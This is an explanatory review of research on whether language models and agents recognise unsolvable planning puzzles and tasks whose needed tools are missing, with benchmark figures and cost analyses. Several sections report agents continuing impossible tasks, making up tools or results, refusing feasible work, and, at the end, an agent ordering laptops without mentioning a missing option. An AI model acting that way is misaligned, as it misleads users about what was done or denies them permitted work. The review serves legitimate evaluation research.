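In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and claimed that it could identify unsolvable problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* using Blocksworld, a classic planning domain in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. o1-preview found valid plans for 97.8% of 600 solvable tasks with three to five blocks.

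The researchers made 100 of the solvable tasks unsolvable by adding a condition of the form "x is on y" to the goal. For example, if the goal already puts block A on block B, it cannot also put A on C. In everyday English, A might count as being on B if it rests on C and C rests on B, so the researchers gave the model the full PDDL description, which excludes this reading.

They also tested a version that replaces the meaningful names with random strings. The model responded to the unsolvable tasks as follows:

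| Response | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the task is unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Returns an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Returns a full plan, which cannot work | 54% | 79% |

Valmeekam and colleagues counted the empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only if the initial state already meets the goal. An empty plan without an explanation is not abstention either, since the user does not learn that the task is impossible.

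Recognising these tasks does not require a search. The arm can always put every block on the table and then build any arrangement, so a Blocksworld goal is infeasible only if no arrangement satisfies it. A set of "x is on y" conditions is contradictory if it puts one block on two others, puts two blocks on the same block, or arranges blocks in a circle. A program can check for all three in a single pass through the goal. An exhaustive search would also be easy, since five blocks have only 866 possible states, including those in which the arm holds a block.

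Random names make the contradiction harder to see, because the model first has to work out from the action definitions that an object can never stand in a certain relation to two others at once. The two tests also differ slightly in that only the prompt with random names included a worked example.

o1-preview never called a solvable task unsolvable when the tasks used normal names, but with random names it did so for 69 of the 600 solvable tasks (11.5%). Only 16 of the 85 random-name tasks that it called unsolvable actually were. This share is low partly because the test had only 100 unsolvable tasks, but even with equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks, only 58% of these verdicts would be correct. Earlier models had almost never called any task unsolvable.

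The o1-preview model was also expensive compared with an exact planner. It cost $42.12 per 100 tasks, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. The planner Fast Downward solved each solvable Blocksworld task in a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

### Ten unsolvable tasks in five domains

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a broader test with older models. Their benchmark has 50 tasks in five domains, and two of the ten tasks in each domain have no solution. The domains are Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms), Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages), LoadBalancing (servers share internet traffic) and Hospital (patients need suitable beds). The models read the tasks in ordinary English, and the benchmark checks their answers against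 a PDDL description that the models don't see.

Each model attempted every task with six prompting strategies and three agent architectures, which gave 1,800 episodes. With the prompting strategies, the model had to return either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". With the agent architectures, it could inspect the current state, take actions one at a time, or declare the task unsolvable. An inapplicable action ended the episode. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

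They used it correctly in only 32 of the 360 episodes with an unsolvable task, or 8.9%. The rate was 22 of 240 with the prompting strategies and 10 of 120 with the agents. The stronger planners did better, but still missed most of the unsolvable tasks:

| Model | Unsolvable episodes recognised (of 90) | Best success rate on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 65.0% |
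| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1 | 25.0% |

Of the 22 correct declarations of unsolvability with prompting strategies, 13 came from one easy Gripper task, in which neither gripper is free at the start and neither holds a ball. The robot needs a free gripper to pick up a ball, and only dropping a ball frees a gripper, so it can never pick one up. On the other nine unsolvable tasks, the models were right in only nine of 216 episodes (4.2%). With these strategies, no model recognised the other unsolvable Gripper task, which has a locked room, or either of the two unsolvable Blocksworld tasks.

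The quick tests from the previous section would catch many of these cases. The delete relaxation shows that the robot can never hold a ball, and that a package cannot reach its destination if the city has no truck. Adding up capacities shows that the servers cannot carry the load. A goal with a circular tower passes the delete relaxation, but a program can find the circle by following the blocks from one to the next.

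More elaborate prompting did not clearly help. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model generate and score several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt, but each recognised two of 40 unsolvable tasks. Asking the model to think step by step, or to criticise and revise its draft, raised this to six of 40. An agent version that used a second call to the same model to review each action recognised none. With only ten unsolvable tasks and one run of each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

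The models wrongly called a task unsolvable in only one of the 1,440 episodes with a solvable task, and their other 32 declarations that a task was unsolvable were correct. An agent could therefore take such a declaration seriously. But a model starting to plan is almost no evidence that a plan exists, since 18.6% of the tasks in the remaining 1,767 episodes were unsolvable, compared with 20% overall.

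### Newer models

The four models are much older than the leading ones of late 2026. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from the summer of 2024. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for such models, and they caution that reasoning models may behave differently.

Newer models are better at finding plans. On 360 competition-style tasks from Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. But these tasks test only whether a model can find plans, and the results for o1-preview show that a model can do that well and still be poor at noticing when none exists.

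GPT-5.6 scored 97.0% on the infeasible trips in TREK, which suggests that newer models may be better at recognising problems with no solution too. But the agent could look up the data that made those trips infeasible, so the score does not show how well it would recognise a contradiction that follows from the rules of a puzzle.

Harder wording led to false abstentions with o1-preview, but it does not always do so. In the Blocksworld tests of *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), renaming every predicate lowered the success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model tested there produced more malformed plans and more inapplicable actions, but it never refused to give a plan.

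Developers can also train a model to report infeasibility. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a training method with separate labels for problems that have no solution and problems that are solvable but too hard for the model. It penalises the model for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, since a model could otherwise earn rewards by giving up. The two labels distinguish infeasibility from search failure, but the model's choice of label does not prove that the label is correct.

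### Budgets below the optimal cost

In *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, Zhang and Liu (2025) reported much better results for GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning. They gave each Blocksworld action a cost, such as 1 for picking up a block and 3 for stacking it on another, and each task a budget. An exhaustive search had found the lowest possible cost of each task. When the budget was below this cost, GPT-4.1 recognised most of the tasks as infeasible.

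The table compares this with how often GPT-4.1 found a valid plan when the budget was exactly the lowest possible cost, and when there was no budget:

| Steps in the shortest plan | Budget too low: recognised as infeasible | Budget just sufficient: plan found | No budget: plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 57% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 14% | 38% |
| 6 | 95% | 2% | 40% |
| 12 | 73% | 0% | 36% |

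The second and third columns need to be read together. With six steps, GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the infeasible tasks but solved only 2% of the feasible ones with the smallest sufficient budget. Zhang and Liu do not report how many of the other 98% it wrongly called infeasible, so the published figures are compatible with its verdicts being either worthless or very reliable. If it called all of them infeasible, it gave that verdict slightly more often for feasible tasks (98%) than for infeasible ones (95%), and the verdict would be worthless. If it returned faulty plans for all of them instead, its verdicts would be very reliable.

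GPT-4.1 could plausibly have got the infeasible tasks right for the wrong reason, by making a plan and calling the task infeasible if that plan exceeded the budget. Without a budget, its successful plans cost roughly 14% to 25% more than the cheapest ones. If the cheapest plan costs 20 and the model's plan costs 24, it would correctly reject a budget of 19, but it would also reject budgets of 20 to 23, which are sufficient. Bui and colleagues made the same kind of inference when they took HiMAP-Travel's overspending as evidence of infeasibility.

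A model that usually finds an optimal plan would make this mistake less often. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 frequently found optimal plans for complex block-stacking tasks. But finding an optimal plan does not prove that no better one exists.

Researchers could test whether a model can tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones by giving it each task twice, once with a budget equal to the lowest cost and once with a budget one unit lower. A model that rejected every tight budget would be right only half the time.

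Zhang and Liu mainly studied CATS, a system that combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more time on those that have done well so far. The language model rates how promising each action is, from "Impossible" to "Almost Certain", and the search gives higher rewards to cheaper plans. When the budget was too low, the system rated every possible next action "Impossible", which Zhang and Liu counted as detecting infeasibility.

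The CATS paper calls this detection reliable but gives no detection or false-abstention rates. The rating comes from a language model, so it does not prove that a task is infeasible. When the budget was just enough for a plan to exist, CATS with GPT-4.1 found one for 71% of six-step tasks but only 6% of twelve-step tasks. Failing to find a plan for a twelve-step task is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence that the budget is too low.

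### Why the detection rates differ

Much of the gap between GPT-4.1's 73–100% and the 8.9% in the Barcelona study could come from differences in how readily the models call tasks impossible. A model that does so readily will score well on infeasible tasks even if it also rejects many feasible ones, and without GPT-4.1's false-abstention rate, we can't tell whether it does this. The models in the Barcelona study almost always attempted a plan.

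The tasks also differ in how obvious the possible problem is. A budget prompts the model to compare it with the cost of a plan, and even a rough estimate will show that a very low budget is insufficient. For example, a model can easily see that picking up one block and stacking it on another costs 4, which exceeds a budget of 3. In the Barcelona tasks, nothing draws attention to the locked room or the missing truck, and the model has to notice that every plan depends on it. A model that can compare a cost with a budget may still be unable to do this.

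The model may matter too, since GPT-4.1 is newer than the four models in the Barcelona study. But it solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, so exceptional planning ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Testing GPT-4.1 on the Barcelona tasks and the four older models on the low budgets would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the type of task.

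### Impossible river crossings in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also overlook infeasibility in their own tests. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, but some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The paper concluded that the models' accuracy collapses once a puzzle is complex enough, and it attracted wide attention as evidence that these models cannot really reason.

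In this puzzle, n actors and their n agents must cross a river. The boat holds k people and cannot cross empty. An actor may not be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for more. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that the evaluation counted these puzzles as model failures. The prompt asked for a complete list of moves, and a simulator checked whether they reached the goal, so a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible could not score. Lawsen suggests that models lost points for such answers, but he gives no examples.

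Lawsen was right about the river crossings, although he wrote the reply largely with the language model Claude Opus and later corrected errors in another part of it. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he intended the reply as satire.

The team could have checked this exactly with very little computation. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 states. At most 298 groups of one to three people can board the boat, so a breadth-first search would examine fewer than 2.5 million moves, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The real search is much smaller because only 380 of the states satisfy the rule about actors and agents.

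Relaxing the puzzle to the older one of missionaries and cannibals makes the check smaller still. In that puzzle, the cannibals may not outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The agents correspond to the missionaries and the actors to the cannibals. If there is an agent on a bank, every actor there must have their own agent present, so the actors cannot outnumber the agents. Every solution to the actors' puzzle would therefore solve the missionaries' puzzle too. The relaxed puzzle tracks only how many people of each type are on the first bank and where the boat is, so it has at most 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 states for six pairs. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) had already proved that it has no solution for six or more pairs and three seats, so the actors' puzzle has none either.

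There is also a short proof that a person can check by hand. Whenever agents are on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise the actor would be with someone else's. This leads to a condition that holds throughout any legal sequence of crossings with six pairs: the starting bank has at least four agents when the boat is there, and at least three when the boat is on the other bank.

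The condition holds at the start, when all six agents are on the left. Now consider each possible crossing:

- If the boat leaves while all six agents are on the left, it takes at most three of them, so at least three remain.
- If it leaves while four or five agents are on the left, it cannot take all of them. There will still be agents on both banks, so everyone must travel with their partner, and three seats have room for only one pair. At least three agents remain.
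- If it returns while there are agents on both banks, it must bring back either one complete pair or all the agents from the right. At least four agents are then on the left.
- If it returns while all six agents are on the left, it can bring back only actors, and all six agents stay there.

The goal requires all the agents to be on the right, which the condition rules out. The states that meet the condition form a certificate of infeasibility of the kind Eriksson and colleagues described. The same argument applies to more than six pairs, because even more agents are then on the left after the first crossings.

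Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of the paper, explaining that these need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They argued that their main finding still stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake in the three-pair puzzle around the fourth move.

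This is a fair reply, since impossible puzzles cannot explain failures on solvable ones. But the failures may partly reflect trouble applying the rule about actors and agents. In a published reasoning trace for two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal moves as violations of the rule, then accepted a move that did break it and declared the puzzle solved. A model that makes such mistakes could also wrongly classify a solvable puzzle as impossible.

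Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only. They used two to 100 pairs and boats with two to four seats, and ran each puzzle ten times. The model reliably solved even the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, the largest puzzles that can be solved with a boat of that size. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and an agent that gave up on large puzzles would abandon many easy ones.

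The new test used a different model, so it does not show that Shojaee and colleagues' models would have done equally well. It also gave the largest groups a four-seat boat, which makes the crossing much easier.

Both teams also noticed that models spend fewer tokens on reasoning once a puzzle becomes too hard for them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as implicit recognition that the task is infeasible. But they saw the effect in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which always has a solution. At most, the drop could mean that the model predicts that it will fail. Part of the drop also comes from early mistakes, which end the attempt when a model solves the puzzle in stages and so reduce the total number of tokens.

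The Tower of Hanoi can still be infeasible if the answer has to fit within a fixed length. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks therefore require about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000, so no model, however capable, could list all the moves for 13 or more disks within the models' limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that the models' first errors came long before the limit, for example around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

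Asking for a different form of answer can make an infeasible request feasible. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and writing a well-known program is a different skill from carrying out the moves one by one.

Later researchers checked whether their river-crossing puzzles could be solved before using them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports a preliminary analysis of puzzles with up to ten pairs. It confirmed that a two-seat boat is enough for at most three pairs and a three-seat boat for at most five. With a four-seat boat, every puzzle in the test had a solution.

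## Removing a needed tool: how often agents continue and what it costs

Noticing a missing tool should be easier than proving that a puzzle has no solution, because an agent can read its list of tools before it starts. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took needed tools away from agents and told the agents to stop if a task had become impossible. The best of nine models carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, and the worst with 73.9%. Runs that carried on used two to five times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

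### How FeasiGen makes tasks infeasible

The FeasiGen method starts from four public benchmarks whose tasks each come with a fixed list of tools. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and FeasiGen records which tools they call in their successful runs. The tools called in every successful run are considered "critical", and FeasiGen removes all of them from the list.

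Suppose a user wants to pay an invoice. One run calls a login tool, an invoice search and a payment tool. Another calls only the search and the payment tool, and a third also converts the currency. Only the search and the payment tool appear in all three runs, so the agents under test have to work without either.

A tool that every solution needs appears in every successful run, so it is always in C. But a tool can also be in C because all three models happened to prefer it. If each model independently chose a dictionary over an encyclopedia 80% of the time, all three would choose the dictionary about 51% of the time (0.8³). Models with similar training probably share preferences, which makes such coincidences more likely. A tool's presence in C is therefore evidence that the task needs it, but unlike CGAP's search of the tool catalogue, it does not rule out a plan that none of the three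 models tried.

Two annotators checked a sample of 283 of the 1,036 infeasible tasks to see how often the method goes wrong, looking for a remaining tool that could do the job of the missing ones. After discussing the 12 tasks they disagreed on, they confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the same work, as when FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two, the user had already supplied the information the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five.

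If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks are still feasible. An agent that correctly continues with one of them is counted as wrong, which can change the overall rates by at most about five percentage points.

The benchmark seems too large for the method described. According to the paper, a task stayed in only if all three models completed it and shared the same critical tools. But GPT-5.5 completed only 45.9% of the 209 original tasks from API-Bank, or about 96, while the benchmark contains 184 infeasible tasks from that source. For τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, it completed about 32 of 165 tasks, and the benchmark has 107 infeasible ones. The runs used to build the benchmark may have had a different prompt or a looser definition of success, or one original task may have produced several infeasible versions. If some of the runs compared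 for shared tools had failed, the overlap would be weaker evidence that removing a tool makes the task infeasible, and the case for infeasibility would rest mainly on the annotators.

### How often the agents continued

The prompt told each agent to check, before acting, whether the available tools were enough for the task. If they were not, it had to reply with only the word STOP and a short note on what was missing. It was not allowed to fill the gap with its own knowledge or unrelated tools. A run counts here as a false continuation if the agent never stopped, either at the start or later.

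The table also includes each model's success rate on the original tasks and a joint score from the paper's Appendix D. The joint score is the share of all tasks that the agent handled correctly, meaning it completed a feasible task or stopped on an infeasible one. All figures are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Model | False continuation | Success on original tasks | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
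| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 47.2% |

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest original tasks, possibly because they are quicker to stop in general and also refuse some feasible tasks. The false-continuation rate would not show this, since a model that always stopped would score 0%, the best possible result.

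The joint score penalises unnecessary stopping, but an agent that always stopped would still score 36.8% on average. On τ-bench it would score 39.3%, because 107 of the 272 tasks are infeasible, while none of the nine models scored above 37.1%. The models completed so few of the feasible tasks there that they would have scored higher by refusing everything. The joint score also treats refusing a feasible task and failing at it as the same error, so the paper does not show how often the agents refused feasible tasks.

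AgentAbstain gives each agent two versions of the same task, one with an obstacle and one without. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it acts on the feasible version and declines the other, so an agent that always declines scores zero. On pairs where the obstacle is a missing tool, Liu and colleagues report scores of 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.4% for GPT-5.5 and 38.0% for the older GPT-4o.

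GPT-5.5 performed similarly on the two benchmarks. On AgentAbstain, it declined the infeasible version in 77.8% of the pairs where it handled the feasible version correctly, and it declined 76.5% of FeasiGen's tasks. Together, the 75.4% and the 77.8% imply that it handled about 97% of the feasible versions correctly. It therefore wrongly refused at most a few per cent of them, so its good results are not just due to a habit of refusing. But AgentAbstain has fewer than 40 pairs of this type, and each model attempted them only once.

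### Planning before acting

Cheng and colleagues also divided the work between two models. A planner first works out which steps and capabilities the task needs, and an executor then calls the tools. With this arrangement, false continuation fell sharply:

| Planner | Working alone | With a separate executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
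| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The ranges cover different executors, but the choice of executor made a difference of at most five percentage points, less than the choice of planner. The researchers suggest that a planner exposes a missing tool because it has to list the required capabilities before any tool is called, whereas a single agent may notice that a tool is missing only when it needs it.

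However, the models that were worst at stopping on their own became the best planners. The pairs worked only on infeasible tasks, so these planners may just be more likely to call any task impossible. The pairs' joint scores of up to 67.9% cannot rule this out, because they combine each pair's results on infeasible tasks with the success rate of the executor working alone on the original tasks. A planner that rejected every feasible task would have received the same score. Running the pairs on the 2,327 original tasks would show how many the planners reject.

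Writing a complete plan first does not guarantee that a model will notice an impossible step. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models plan every tool call before anything ran. In 100 of the tasks, the researchers had removed an essential tool and changed the request to require it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 75% of these tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% and Qwen3VL-235B 7%. The study did not test the same models acting without a plan, so planning may still have helped them.

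How a test creates the obstacle also affects how easily models notice it. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but 30% of those with a missing tool. In AgentAbstain the order was reversed. Among the pairs whose feasible version GPT-4o handled correctly, it declined 15.5% of the tasks with conflicting constraints and 47.5% of those with a missing tool. A detection rate from one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do on other requests.

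### Reasoning mode and model size

Turning on the optional reasoning mode lowered false continuation by 14.6 percentage points for both Qwen3.5-35B (from 75.7% to 61.1%) and Qwen3.5-122B (from 72.4% to 57.8%). But it raised the rate for the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 40.0% to 44.7%.

Almost all of that increase came from StableToolBench. With reasoning on, the model often added suggestions, such as outside services the user could try, when it should have stopped. Without reasoning, it was more likely to answer briefly, for instance by saying it had no tool for generating a certain kind of identifier. Some of the longer answers may also have told the user that the tool was missing, and the user would have lost little in those cases.

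With reasoning, all three models used fewer tokens on the tasks where they stopped. Qwen3.5-35B's average fell the most, from 7,080 tokens to 2,510, probably because it stopped after fewer tool calls, which saved more tokens than the extra reasoning added.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that reasoning made models more likely to make up a tool or misuse an irrelevant one when the tool they needed was missing. They wrote requests for 296 tools. Only one particular tool could satisfy each request, and they withheld it, leaving the model with either no tools or a single irrelevant one. With an irrelevant tool present, turning on reasoning raised the rate of these errors from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. With no tools, the rates were much lower, but reasoning still raised them slightly.

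They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before each call. With no tools available, the original model made up a tool in 34.8% of cases. Training without written reasoning raised this to 41.4%, and training with it raised it to 90.2%. Training rewarded the model on tasks where calling a tool was correct, and the model apparently learned to reason towards a call whether or not a suitable tool existed.

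The two studies used different models and counted different errors, so they do not directly contradict each other. The prompt may also explain part of the difference. FeasiGen's prompt included an instruction to check whether the task was feasible, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to do this. Developers should test reasoning mode with their own prompts and tools before relying on it to detect infeasible tasks.

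Larger models are not always better at stopping. In Cheng and colleagues' table, the false continuation rate is 48.9% for the 27B Qwen3.5 model and 57.8% for the 122B model, although they write that the rate falls steadily with size in that family. The 122B model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, so its total size may be misleading. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate rose by 29.3% between the 70B and 405B models. When the 405B model called no tools, it was less likely than the 70B model to refuse explicitly and more likely to offer a partial answer or a conditional suggestion. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than model size.

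### Answers without the missing tool

Agents sometimes gave a correct answer even though the needed tool was missing. In 91 of 100 such cases that the researchers examined, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had seen the public benchmarks during training and remembered the answers. If so, success rates on the original tasks may also be too high.

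Memory is only one explanation. A model can add two numbers without a calculator, and it may know a fact that the missing tool would have looked up. These tasks are infeasible only because the prompt forbids the model from using its own knowledge. This rule makes sense for a bank balance, which the model cannot know, but a user who asks for the capital of France would probably prefer an answer to a refusal.

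The paper's count of correct answers is not reliable. It lists 223 for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B, but for every model and benchmark the count equals the number of infeasible tasks on which the agent continued. If the counts were right, every agent that continued would have answered correctly. Qwen3.5-9B would have solved 65% of the tasks without the necessary tools, compared with 57.9% of the original tasks with them, and there would be no failed runs from which to calculate the resources wasted on failure. The table probably counts all continuations, so the true number of correct answers is unknown. The other continuations will include made-up results, which the next section covers.

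### What late discovery costs

Across the nine models, a run that continued on an infeasible task used between 2.3 and 5.0 times as many tokens as one that stopped:

| Model | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,700 | 3,900 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,800 | 10,300 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,300 | 6,000 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,800 | 8,900 | 5.0 |

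The paper opens with a more extreme example, in which an agent without a payment tool uses more than ten times as many resources by continuing as it would by stopping. No model's average ratio came close to that.

The measured ratios compare average token use on tasks where the agent noticed the problem with average token use on tasks where it did not. Because these are different tasks, the ratios do not show how much an agent saves by stopping on a given task. If agents tend to overlook missing tools in long and complicated tasks, the second group would have used more tokens anyway, and the ratio overstates the saving. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an extreme case because it stopped on only one of the 107 infeasible τ-bench tasks. If its token averages weight the four benchmarks equally, as the percentages do, that single task determines a quarter of its average token use when it stops. A fairer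 comparison would run each task twice and force the agent to continue in one of the runs.

On the other hand, no run took more than ten turns, which limited how much an agent could waste. An agent that works for hours on a software project could waste much more.

### When a separate check pays for itself

Suppose an agent runs a separate feasibility check before each task and starts only if the task passes. Whether this saves anything depends on six quantities:

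- p is the share of tasks that are infeasible.
- r is the share of infeasible tasks that the check detects.
- S is the cost of a failed run on an infeasible task.
- c is the cost of the check.
- f is the share of feasible tasks that the check wrongly rejects.
- V is the loss from each wrongly rejected task.

As with the quick tests for job allocation, the average saving has to exceed the cost c. The saving is p·r·S, because the check detects a share p·r of all tasks as infeasible. But this check also rejects a share (1 − p)·f of all tasks by mistake, at a loss of V each, so it is worthwhile only if

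p·r·S > c + (1 − p)·f·V.

Solving for p gives the share of infeasible tasks above which the check pays:

p > (c + f·V) / (r·S + f·V).

GPT-5.5's results give a rough estimate of the break-even point. It used an average of 1,300 tokens when it stopped, which can stand in for c, and S is 6,000. It detected 76.5% of the infeasible tasks, so r = 0.765. If the check never rejects a feasible task, it breaks even when 1,300 / (0.765 × 6,000), or about 28%, of requests are infeasible. Below that share, checking uses more tokens than it saves.

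False abstentions, where the check rejects a feasible task, raise the break-even point. V is the value of completing the task, in tokens, minus the tokens saved by not executing it. If V is 20,000 tokens and the check wrongly rejects 3% of feasible tasks, the break-even point rises to about 37%. V can be much larger for important tasks, and then even a small error rate makes the check not worth running.

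In many settings, far fewer than 28% of requests are infeasible. In TravelPlanner's test set, for example, at most 3% are. At 3%, with the same S and r and no false abstentions, a check would have to use fewer than 138 tokens to be worthwhile. Even a check that used no tokens would be worthwhile only if f·V were below about 142 tokens. If V were 20,000 tokens, that check could wrongly reject at most 0.7% of feasible requests.

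An agent can lower the break-even threshold by making the check part of the run, as FeasiGen's prompt does. The agent has to read the request and the tool descriptions anyway, so the check adds only a few tokens to a feasible task. If the extra reasoning takes 200 tokens and a run that stops still uses 1,300 in total, each detected infeasible task saves 4,700 tokens, and the threshold falls to about 5%.

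Another option is a check that uses less compute. If a small model or an ordinary program could reach the same detection rate with the equivalent of 100 tokens, the break-even point would be about 2%. CGAP's search through the tool catalogue is one candidate.

An agent can also use a quick filter to choose which tasks get the 1,300-token check. Suppose 10% of tasks are infeasible, and the filter flags 90% of these but also 10% of the feasible tasks. Half of the flagged tasks are then infeasible, well above the 28% threshold. The agent can run the 1,300-token check on only the flagged tasks and start the others at once. It will miss the infeasible tasks that the filter doesn't flag, but it skips the longer check on most of the feasible ones.

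### Checking again during the run

A check before the start cannot catch every problem, so an agent may also check as it works whether it is still likely to succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them turn by turn. At each turn, they asked the same model to estimate how much more of its budget it would need, or to declare the task impossible.

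In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved between 28.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64.1% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that later succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

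These savings don't include c, the compute used to ask for the estimates, because Lin and colleagues kept the estimates separate from the runs to avoid mixing the compute used for each. In practice, a model that rereads its whole history at every turn could easily use up the savings.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, included this cost. They tested monitors that read the last three steps of a programming agent's work at regular intervals and stop the run if it seems likely to fail. Let g be the share of the total execution cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and k the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. Monitoring multiplies the cost per solved task by

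(1 − g + m) / (1 − k),

so it saves money only if g > m + k. This is the same trade-off as before, with each lost success valued at the average cost of solving a task.

Claude Opus 5, the monitor that best predicted failure, raised costs in one of its two tests. On 425 programming tasks run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopping runs saved 16.0% of the execution cost, but monitoring added 44.9%. Opus 5 also stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. On a set of tasks with more expensive runs, the same monitor lowered the cost by 26.5%.

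Liang and colleagues got better results from a monitor made of several small models trained on finished runs. Each check cost about $0.00024. The monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% to 30.6% in three of four settings and left it almost unchanged in the fourth. In the setting with the 4.5% saving, it stopped only 5% of the failing runs and let 99% of the successful ones continue.

In another setting, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. This is acceptable if all solved tasks are equally valuable, since the money saved can pay for further attempts. For a user who needs one particular bug fixed, V is much higher than the average cost of a solution, so the same monitor could do more harm than good.

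The checks that need the least extra computation reuse what the run has already computed. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), small linear classifiers use a language model's internal activations to predict failure from the first round of interaction. In a text-based crafting game, stopping the runs that seemed likely to fail reduced the number of generated tokens by 60.2% while keeping 90% of the successful runs. With a stricter target of 95%, the reduction was 45.0%. The developer needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models that run behind an interface. All these monitors predict whether a run will fail, which can happen even when the request is feasible.

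## What agents do when they continue with an impossible task

An agent that continues with an impossible task may waste tokens and can also give the user a false result. In a simulated office system, one agent had to order six laptops with a configuration option that did not exist. It set the quantity to six and clicked "Order Now" without mentioning the missing option in its reasoning at that step.

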